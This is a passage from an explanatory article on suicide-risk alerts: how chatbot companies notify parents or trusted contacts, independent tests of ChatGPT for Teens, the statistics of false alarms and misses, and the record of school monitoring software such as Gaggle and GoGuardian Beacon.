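| Gemini, in development | Chats about hurting oneself | Not known | Parent | Not known | Yes, by a banner | Not known |
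| Claude, adults | Suicide or self-harm, including in fiction | None described | Only the user | Helplines and a safety-plan tool | Yes, by a banner | User can dismiss each banner |
| Atlanta study, in testing | Signs of distress on social media | None described | Teenager, then parents, then emergency responders | Advice suited to the level of risk | Yes, told on joining | Taking part is voluntary |

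### Who chooses the recipient

These systems differ mainly in who chooses the recipient. Users choose their own with Trusted Contact, while the company has decided that parental alerts go to a parent or guardian. In ChatGPT, a teenager can only refuse or end the link and can't name an aunt or a teacher instead.

Users often know something that no classifier can infer from a chat, namely which of the people around them would help. A teenager whose distress is about her father gains little from an alert to him, and it could put her in danger. OpenAI's own case for Trusted Contact rests on the protective effect of social connection. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, adds in the company's announcement that naming someone in advance, by one's own choice, can make it easier to reach out later. (Choice is worth less to someone whose controlling partner insists on being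 the contact.)

However, an opt-in system will miss people who never choose a contact. Rottenberg had a therapist, parents and a best friend, and told none of them. She might have named one of them as a contact on a better day, or she might have ignored the setting. For minors, Meta quotes Larry Magid, the head of the online safety group ConnectSafely, who advocated for its approach. He believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk. His argument is strong when the parent would help, but neither company describes a way to find out whether a parent would.

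The parental alerts are partly voluntary too, which limits their reach. As an invented example, if a fifth of teenage users had linked accounts, the monitor caught 80% of real cases among them, and linked and unlinked teenagers were equally likely to be in danger, parents would hear about 16% of all cases. In this example, doubling the number of linked accounts would help more than making the software perfect. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists three things the public doesn't know: how many accounts are linked, how long notifications take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send them. The group had been more positive a year earlier, when its senior director Robbie Torney called the parental controls a good starting point in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

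Other critics object that the companies ask for trust before showing results. The experts interviewed in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) want OpenAI to prove that it deserves trust before anyone relaxes scrutiny of such products. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of alerts that never reached parents. Constantino considers existing parental controls on social media relatively untested as protection against serious harm. He has an interest in this view because he is developing an alternative, but the companies have published little that would rebut it.

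Schenck and AssembleDebug raise a different worry about Gemini's banner. A child who learns that a parent will hear about certain chats may stop having them, and then the chatbot can't detect anything and the parent learns nothing. They pose this as a question and have no data. If this does happen, hiding the alerts would only delay it, because a teenager whose parent comes to her looking worried will work out where the information came from. She may then trust the chatbot less than if it had warned her. Trusted Contact runs the risk of putting users off. Meta and OpenAI haven't explained what they think teenagers should know when an alert is sent.

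Privacy also depends on who at the company reads the conversation before anyone outside it is alerted. In the OpenAI and Meta systems, a reviewer the teenager doesn't know may read her most private messages in place of her parents. Review prevents some false alerts, but it also means a person reads the chat even when no alert follows. Anthropic's banner doesn't need a reviewer because an error at worst shows users a message they can close.

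Leaving out the transcript protects the user but makes the alert harder to interpret. Lena's father would receive the same few words whether she was in danger or rehearsing. In its sample message to trusted contacts, OpenAI acknowledges that the system may have misread the conversation. The recipient has to find out by asking the user, so the result depends heavily on how well their conversation goes.

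### What happens after the alert

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests that the contact find a private moment with the user, let them talk and, if there is reason to worry, ask plainly about suicide. It cites research showing that the question does not increase suicidal thoughts. The contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. If the user doesn't answer, the contact can consider approaching someone else who might check on them, and should call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. An alert can therefore lead to the involvement of people the user never chose, including the police.

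When OpenAI launched the parental controls in 2025, it was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services itself, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. Its current help page for parents does not mention OpenAI doing this, and advises parents to call emergency services themselves.

Meta is building a way to contact the emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. Neither the user nor a parent would choose the recipient. The company already makes such referrals for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and reports more than 19,000 worldwide in a year. Some lead to wellness checks, in which first responders visit a person to see whether they are safe.

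The 19,000 referrals show how often Meta acted. With that total, Meta doesn't publish how many of those people were in danger, how many were found in time by responders, or how many visits made things worse. The referrals could represent thousands of timely rescues or many frightening visits to people who were never at risk, but are most likely a mixture.

Experience with posts may not apply to chats. A post usually has an audience, so a friend may respond to it or tell the responders that it was a song lyric. A chat with Meta AI may have no other reader. In that case, an alert is more valuable if the danger is real, but no friend can correct the system if it is wrong.

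Researchers could get better evidence, without withholding help from anyone in obvious danger, by comparing many users who scored just above the alert threshold with many who scored just below it. Lena scored 0.72, and the threshold was 0.70. A user who scored 0.69 that night would have been in much the same state, as far as the software could tell, but would not have set off an alert. The comparison could show whether alerts near the threshold do more good than harm, but not what they do in the clearest emergencies. Human review complicates the comparison, because reviewers decide not to send alerts for some users above the threshold. Finding out what happened to both groups is harder. The operator knows which messages it sent, but unless the families agree to a follow-up, it may never learn whether a parent talked to the teenager, took away her phone or called the police.

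## How often do the alerts miss a crisis or raise a false one?

OpenAI has published no figures on how often its parental alerts miss a crisis or raise a false one, so outsiders have to test them by posing as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, did this in the summer of 2026. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and calls on OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work.

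The testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August and half afterwards. They registered most of the accounts as 13- to 17-year-olds. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and it turned down sexual roleplay. It did much worse at bringing in someone who could help.

### More than a dozen accounts and no alerts

To test the alerts, the institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. The testers played four characters aged 13 to 17, each with a backstory and a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, even though the characters, unlike those in borderline cases such as Lena's, said explicitly what was wrong within the first few exchanges.

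Alerts did arrive on two other accounts, both belonging to supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent. The testers had used these accounts for weeks to run a long list of mental health prompts.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Both within an hour |

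Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its figure from the second column. The figure is correct, but it isn't a detection rate, because all 450 prompts came from one imaginary child, and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover. On this account, the system promptly sent one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. It sent no more as the conversations continued, and neither alert showed when the worrying chat had taken place.

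The institute concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying chats, not on how serious any single chat is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then discloses a crisis for the first time may be no better protected than someone with a new account. But the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the others in other ways. For example, all four alerts came from paid accounts, while the accounts that produced none were free. It is also unclear whether the classifier missed the conversations that led to no alert, or flagged them and a reviewer decided against one.

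### OpenAI's reply

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. An OpenAI representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, because connecting a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI aims to send alerts in under an hour.

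The institute learned about the delay, which it puts at roughly three hours, when OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report. It then checked its accounts and found that some links had been less than three hours old and others older. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't specify in its note how many links were in each group. If ten were old enough, the delay can't explain most of the test's results, but if only two or three were, the test provides little evidence of how the alerts work once they are active. Either way, OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after the review, so a parent who linked accounts that summer could have believed for several hours that the alerts were on when they were not.

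*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute's summary of its findings, discloses that the institute is funded partly by industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial control. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) names OpenAI among Common Sense Media's funders. The institute gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, even though this funding might be expected to soften the verdict.

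One of the four characters, 14-year-old "Amara", lives with an abusive father and says at one point that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counts the missing alert as a failure, but if the linked parent had been her father, an alert might have put her in more danger than no alert. The institute doesn't resolve this difficulty.

### Missed referrals

The institute also examined what ChatGPT told the teenagers themselves. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers ran these prompts before and after the launch.

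| Share of the 201 replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical) | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The third row shows that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. It had missed almost as many before the launch, and the three-point difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, that share fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some resource stayed at 88%. Replies about substance use improved from 4% to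 58%.

The new settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods. The company told Fried that its own, larger dataset shows more hotline resources reaching under-18s over the same months. Both claims can be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them are in distress, even if the chatbot names a hotline in a smaller share of the cases that need one.

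Before the launch, nearly every reply to these 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards only 13% did. This change has drawn less notice but may matter as much. A question is the easiest way to correct a missed crisis or a false alarm, and it was all that Lena's case needed.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The institute's test provides a lot of evidence about misses but almost none about false alerts, because nobody has counted how many parents receive an alert when there is no crisis. The share of users in danger gives a rough idea of how common false alerts might be. It was 2% of students in the school example, and it is far smaller among users of a general-purpose chatbot.

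OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It appears not to have published a newer figure. If the same share applied to the billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed by September 2026, it would amount to 1.5 million people a week. OpenAI calls the estimate initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change it a lot. The estimate also leaves out any kind of distress that OpenAI's detection methods miss.

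Suppose a monitor watches a million users for a week, and 1,500 of them are in crisis. The table shows the results at two levels of accuracy. The first pair of figures comes from the test of SHIELD, which assessed chatbots' replies rather than users' distress, so it only illustrates the calculation. The second pair is invented.

| | Sensitivity 59.4%, specificity 94.9% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99.9% |
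|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 891 | 1,200 |
| Real cases missed | 609 | 300 |
| False alerts | about 50,900 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.7% | 55% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from specificity. If the first monitor caught every real case but still flagged 5.1% of harmless users, only 2.9% of its alerts would be real. If it instead kept its poor sensitivity but flagged just 0.1% of harmless users, 47% of its alerts would be real.

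Specificity is also the figure that laboratory tests are most likely to overstate. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the health company Verily, tested Verily's crisis filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. On 1,800 messages written by language models, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the harmless ones were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. A filter can separate the two without being good at detecting distress. On a second set of 794 messages, drawn from material about suicide and self-harm, sensitivity hardly changed but specificity fell to 85.9%. The filter flagged about one in seven harmless messages in this set, compared with one in 125 in the first.

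This filter classifies single messages, and OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, about 6% of the filter's flags would be correct if it performed as it did on the first set, and about 0.3% if it performed as it did on the second. The true shares would be somewhat higher because the filter also flags other crises, such as abuse and psychosis. Nelson and colleagues made a similar projection for a setting where 2% of messages are real cases, and found that 72% of flags would be correct using the first set's figures. They still conclude that even the best models will raise too many false alarms to act without human review.

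They also tested OpenAI's general moderation model, which is not the system behind the parental alerts. On the first set, it raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages. If 2% of messages were crises, about 90% of its flags would be right, a higher share than Verily's. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 90% even though the model missed more than half of the crisis messages.

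### What reviewers can and can't repair

Human review can filter out false alerts. In the first column of the table, reviewers would receive about 51,800 flagged users. Suppose they dismiss 95% of the false alerts and confirm 90% of the real ones (again, invented figures). Parents would then receive about 2,500 false alerts and 800 real ones, so 24% of the alerts they received would be real, rather than 1.7% without review.

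Reviewers never see the 609 missed users. They also wrongly dismiss 89 real cases, so the share of real cases that lead to an alert falls from 59% to 53%. Companies that describe human review as a safeguard are right that it makes the alerts more trustworthy, but they tend not to mention that it also means slightly fewer real cases lead to an alert.

Staffing is another limit. In the first column, reviewers would have to read 58 cases to find one real one, and they could hardly do that within an hour for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company would have to make its software flag fewer cases, and reviewers could not see the crises it then missed. Reviewers tired from dismissing 57 false alarms may also dismiss the real one. Nelson and colleagues give alert fatigue as a reason to filter alerts before they reach the people who must act on them.

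People can find missed cases if they are given unflagged conversations to read. In the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians confirmed 80 missed cases among only 344 conversations. The yield was high partly because a second AI model had picked out those conversations, and partly because Ash's users are far more likely to be in distress than ChatGPT's. About one in 100 Ash conversations involves a real case. The same work on a general-purpose chatbot would turn up far fewer cases.

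### How well can software read distress?

A monitor can't be more accurate than its signal allows. Earlier systems for inferring emotion relied heavily on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A scowl therefore has low sensitivity and poor specificity as a test for anger. Better cameras don't solve this, because facial movements themselves are unreliable signs of what a person feels.

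Text has an advantage over faces because people can write how they feel, and language models now handle such statements well. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a set of three studies and one of the more favourable evaluations, found that the models can detect risk of suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, but that their severity ratings need better calibration.

Most of the errors occur in judging severity. The studies collected in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* show that chatbots do adequately with very high and very low risk but fail in between. In one study of veterans, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Those models are long out of date. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports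 that newer chatbots respond much better to direct statements but still have trouble with indirect or ambiguous ones. In one study it cites, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that only implied suicidal intent.

In *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), Common Sense Media found that chatbots responded appropriately to short, clear messages but missed warning signs scattered through longer chats. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the text-based helpline Crisis Text Line, found almost no research on live crisis detection in consumer chatbots. They conclude that nobody outside the companies knows how accurately these systems identify suicidal teenagers.

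*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested language models on sorting call transcripts into two levels of risk. The models identified high-risk calls well enough to justify further tests as an aid for helpline staff, but they had more trouble identifying milder suicidal thoughts. Because the models worked from transcripts, the study doesn't show whether a caller's tone of voice would have helped.

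Most of this research tests alerts against clinicians' judgments, which may themselves be wrong. Clinicians label each message as a crisis or not, and they often agree. The two who labelled Verily's messages agreed almost perfectly. But clinicians can agree that a message expresses risk without knowing what its writer will do. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. A monitor with 99% sensitivity against clinicians' labels flags 99% of the messages they labelled as crises, but it can also repeat any mistakes they share.

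### Whose distress gets misread

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the better monitor in the table has a specificity of 99.9% for most users but 99.5% for people who write in a particular dialect. If both groups are equally likely to be in danger, the second group gets five times as many false alerts per person, and 19% of its alerts are real, compared with 55% for the first group. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would be hard to see in a company's overall statistics.

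Age is the best-documented difference. Chatbots most often miss risk when users hint, joke and reveal things gradually, as teenagers tend to do. Zuromski and colleagues found no evaluation framework specifically for young people, and the researchers who simulate teenagers are adults who have to guess how teenagers write. The Youth AI Safety Institute detected no meaningful difference between ChatGPT's replies to accounts registered as 13 and as 17. On the same mental health prompts, the replies also became harder to read after the launch, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level, so a younger teenager may not understand the advice even when it is right.

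Evidence on language and culture is thinner. Nearly all the evaluations that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed were in English, as were all of Verily's messages, so the Arabic study is a rare exception. Results also vary among English speakers. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai and colleagues found that frequent use of "I", a well-known sign of depression, was linked to depression in white Americans but not in Black Americans. Models that predicted depression from Facebook posts also did worse for Black users, even when trained on Black users' posts, so more varied training data may not be enough to fix this.

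In the institute's one suggestive result on disability, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the institute's experts judged that none of the prompts called for one. An unnecessary helpline number does little harm, but if the system behind the alerts made the same mistake, the parents of teenagers with ADHD would be alerted far more often than those of their classmates. No public data show whether it makes this mistake.

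### Which error is worse

Most operators and many clinicians consider a missed crisis worse than a false alarm, because a death can't be reversed, while a family can usually recover from an awkward conversation. OpenAI accepts some false positives for this reason. It compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Nelson and colleagues also built their filter to favour catching crises over avoiding false alarms. The institute wants ChatGPT to name a hotline in every reply to a teenager who needs one, and considers it unacceptable for 15 minutes of explicit talk about suicide to pass without an alert.

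Those who worry more about false alarms reply that a patient who gets a false positive for a disease can take a second, better test, but there isn't one for Lena's state of mind, and her father may act before anyone has checked. False alarms can also cause misses later. The institute itself warns that teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one matters. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none of whom had used a crisis line the chatbot suggested and some of whom found the suggestion distressing. They add that researchers have barely studied how to recognise when involving a parent would itself be dangerous.

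Part of this dispute is about how many false alerts a monitor raises for each real one. The first monitor in the table raises 57, so it does more good than harm only if a real alert helps more than 57 times as much as a false one hurts. For the second monitor, the threshold is only 0.83 times. Someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alert could reasonably accept the second monitor and reject the first.

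Fifty-seven false alarms may be acceptable for reaching one person in danger if each only shows the user a helpline number, but hardly if each goes to a parent or the police. This favours a low threshold for messages that only the user sees and a much higher one for telling anybody else. It also favours asking the user a question before telling anybody else, a step that ChatGPT's replies to teenagers had largely dropped by September 2026.

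## What happened when schools installed distress monitors?

American schools began alerting adults to students' private writing long before chatbot companies did. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, has used the monitoring service Gaggle since 2016, nine years before OpenAI sent its first parental alerts. Few schools counted the results themselves, so journalists, students and survey researchers compiled most of the record.

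### How the software scans and whom it alerts

*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP), describes how Gaggle monitors students. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do in their school account on their own devices. If it detects possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to reviewers at Gaggle. They alert the school if they think the problem may be serious, and phone the school if the danger seems imminent. In the rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student. About 1,500 districts, with some 6 million students, use the service.

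GoGuardian Beacon looks for signs of suicide, self-harm and possible harm to others, and alerts staff the school has designated. According to GoGuardian's *The Student Safety Solution for K-12* (2021), human review was an optional extra and covered only alerts suggesting that a student was actively planning something. Bark scans email, web browsing, documents and messages in a school's Google accounts, including images and video, and alerts parents as well as schools. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021) described it as covering more than 5 million children. Seattle's public schools use Securly, which monitors students' web activity using AI.

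About a dozen companies sell such software. All but two monitor students around the clock, and only six have a human review team, according to a journal article summarised in *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025). With the others, the first person to read a flagged diary entry is presumably someone at the student's school.

### Vancouver: one student in ten

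Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington state, agreed in 2024 to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor, or about $5 per student per year. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students, perhaps because students there write more fiction and poetry.

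One of them was Bryn Foster, whose principal called her in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Other false alarms came from an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. But many alerts were serious, and Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide. A 10% rate isn't absurd, since GoGuardian's product sheet cites a finding that nearly one in five teenagers have seriously considered suicide, but it doesn't show whether Gaggle flagged the right students.

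The reporters asked the district what kind of content Gaggle flagged. Officials sent them links to the screenshots, not realising that anyone with a link could open them without a password. This gave the reporters almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still on them, including poems, college essays, role-play with chatbots and the online diary of a gay teenager with homophobic parents. At least six students had potentially revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity to school officials through the flagged documents.

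The district apologised and defended its use of Gaggle. Gaggle now requires a login to view a screenshot, but only after 72 hours. It argues that emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to open them quickly. That is a reasonable concern, but for those three days anyone with the link can read a student's sensitive writing.

### Lawrence: two alerts in three

Nobody published a count of the false alarms in Vancouver, but there is one for Lawrence, Kansas, where the district had paid Gaggle more than $162,000. The AP obtained the district's data through a records request and published its analysis in August 2025 in *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested*, available on MarketBeat. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that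 arose from homework.

About a third of the alerts were therefore right, a better share than in the invented school example, where a quarter were. But if Lawrence's alerts followed the process that Bryan and Lurye describe, Gaggle's reviewers had already removed the cases they considered harmless. The "real" third also covers everything that Gaggle looks for, so the share of alerts that concerned a student in danger of suicide may have been much lower. (The officials could have made mistakes too. A student who insists that it was only a joke may not be telling the truth.)

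Some errors had consequences before anyone at the school checked them. Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity, and the pictures were automatically removed from the students' Google Drives. The principal's office called the students in, and only those who had kept copies could show that the alert was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. It also credits the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

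Student journalists objected that the software could read their confidential reporting. In April 2024, administrators agreed to exempt them, but in August 2025 nine current and former students sued the district, alleging that it had never honoured the exemption and had violated their privacy and press freedom. During the lawsuit, the district switched from Gaggle to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing it, and took months to answer the students' requests for records about the change.

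A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith over those records requests. In the summer of 2026, she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, over two-thirds of the price of the Gaggle contract, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful, and a jury trial is due in January 2027.

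### Police, hospitals and suspensions

The same AP story covers a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. In August 2023, classmates teased her in a chat on her school account by calling her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

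Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The school may have had little choice, because under a law that Tennessee had passed that year, schools had to tell the police at once about any threat of mass violence. A counsellor might have read the whole chat and talked to the girl, but a rule like this leaves little time for that after an alert.

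A boy at Marana High School in Arizona used his school laptop to draft an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, recounts that the principal phoned his mother within the hour. The district, which uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, suspended the boy although he had never sent the joke and had a spotless record. His family has sued.

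Alerts about suicide can also involve the police. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Officers told the school board that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. Many of the alerts may have been serious, or officers may have chosen hospitalisation because they didn't want to risk being wrong. To tell which, the district would need to know what the examining doctors concluded and how the students were doing months later. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember these evaluations as traumatic.

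The safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received roughly one alert a year for every 800 of the district's more than 100,000 students. In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged one student in ten. Teenagers in the two places can't differ that much, so the Polk County programme probably saw only a selection of the alerts. Nobody can compare districts' records unless the districts agree on what counts as an alert.

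### What teachers and students report

The best national evidence of how common these outcomes are comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit that is critical of school monitoring. CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) surveyed 1,008 teachers but asked only 400 students about monitoring. Of the teachers at schools with monitoring software, 78% reported that it had flagged students for discipline, and 54% that the school had used it to refer students to a counsellor or another qualified adult. When asked what the monitoring was for, 70% named breaches of disciplinary policy and 47% named mental health crises.

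The 78% and 54% figures are the shares of teachers who reported each outcome for at least one student at their school, so a teacher at a school with one detention and 200 referrals to counsellors would count once toward each. The survey shows that discipline was widespread across schools, but it doesn't show what share of alerts led to it. CDT also counts software that lets teachers see students' screens during lessons as monitoring, so some of the discipline may have been for playing games in class.

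In the same survey, 44% of teachers at monitored schools reported that the software had led to contact between students and law enforcement. Among students, 13% reported that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. The figure was 29% among LGBTQ+ students and 9% among others. Several students may have had the same classmate in mind, so 13% is not the share of students who were outed. LGBTQ+ students were also more likely to report that an adult had contacted them or another student out of concern for their mental health (46%, compared with 30% of other students). The software may therefore both help and harm LGBTQ+ students more than others.

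CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) has comparable figures for the summers of 2023 and 2024. The table shows the share of teachers and students at monitored schools who said each outcome had happened to at least one student.

| Outcome of monitoring | Teachers, 2023 | Teachers, 2024 | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble for something done online | 52% | 49% | 42% | 45% |
| Trouble for how a student reacted when confronted | 38% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
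| Contact with law enforcement | 38% | 24% | 26% | 20% |
| Outing | 13% | 7% | 19% | 12% |

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), the newest survey, covered the 2024–25 school year and found no increase in any of these harms. In both 2022 and 2025, 89% of teachers reported monitoring. In the newest survey, 87% of students said their school monitors them, but only half of parents knew their child's school does. Among teachers at monitored schools, 29% said the monitoring extends to students' personal devices.

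The fall in police contact therefore can't come from schools giving up the software. One possible reason is that fewer alerts now go straight to the police. In 2024, 23% of teachers reported that police or other public safety officials received after-hours alerts, down nine percentage points from a year earlier. Another 27% did not know who received them. Discipline for what students do online has hardly changed. Immigration enforcement is a newer worry. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) reports several cases in which immigration officers contacted students after monitoring software had flagged them.

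Outing may have become less common partly because Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in 2023. Removing keywords can't prevent outing entirely, because a student may write about both self-harm and their sexuality on the same page. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Another Durham student confided something for an assignment after the teacher promised confidentiality, and Gaggle passed it to school officials. A classmate said the teacher hadn't known the school was testing the software. Most staff who answered Durham's surveys found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023.

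### The case for monitoring

The most convincing testimony for the alerts comes from the people who receive them. A counsellor in Vancouver gets three or four a month, and in about half of these cases the district contacts the parents immediately. The counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling and that Gaggle is good at catching suicide risk and self-harm. Another counsellor there, Chele Pierce, values even the false alarms because they give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know.

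In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitoring software Gaggle to ask for help. The student could do this because they knew about the monitoring and wrote to the staff member who was reading.

Other students write less when they know they are being monitored. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. About half of the students in CDT's 2022 survey were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew someone was monitoring them. But if the Highline school had kept its software secret, the student there could not have used it to ask for help.

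Counsellors know which students the software found, but not how many of them would have come forward anyway or how many others it missed. A 2023 study by the research institute RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, Bryan and Lurye report, and no research that had comprehensively examined how such programs affect suicide prevention. Many schools bought the software because they had too few counsellors, but Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the study's researchers, argues that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention at such schools.

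RAND's finding means that in 2023 a vendor had no good research to back up a claim that monitoring saves lives. It doesn't mean that monitoring fails, because a programme could save lives for years without anyone measuring it.

### Did GoGuardian Beacon reduce suicides?

The 2025 preprint *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon to 1,236 control counties, using suicide data from 2018 to 2022. Before the pandemic, the two groups had similar youth suicide rates. In 2021–2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

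The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *B* is the rate in the Beacon counties and *C* the rate in the control counties. Suppose both began at 10 suicides per 100,000 young people, and the control counties then rose to 11 while the Beacon counties fell to 8.1. The estimated effect would be −1.9 − 1, or −2.9 per 100,000, and 8.1 is 26.4% below 11. (These rates are invented to match the percentage.)

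Subtracting the earlier rates removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting difference in wealth. This makes the design much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But it measures Beacon's effect only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Beacon. Their similar rates before the pandemic offer some support for this, though the data start in 2018 and so cover only about two years of that period.

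The pandemic then complicated the comparison because counties closed and reopened their schools at different times. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2022) used school calendars and pandemic closures to study whether attending school in person is connected with youth suicide. If it is, and if the Beacon counties reopened on a different schedule from the rest, part of the effect attributed to the software would come from the difference in schedules.

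Districts chose whether to use Beacon, and those that bought suicide-prevention software and kept paying for it may also have hired counsellors or trained teachers in the same years. Adjusting for demographics and region doesn't account for this. Counting only counties with sustained use may add to the bias, because struggling districts are more likely to drop a subscription.

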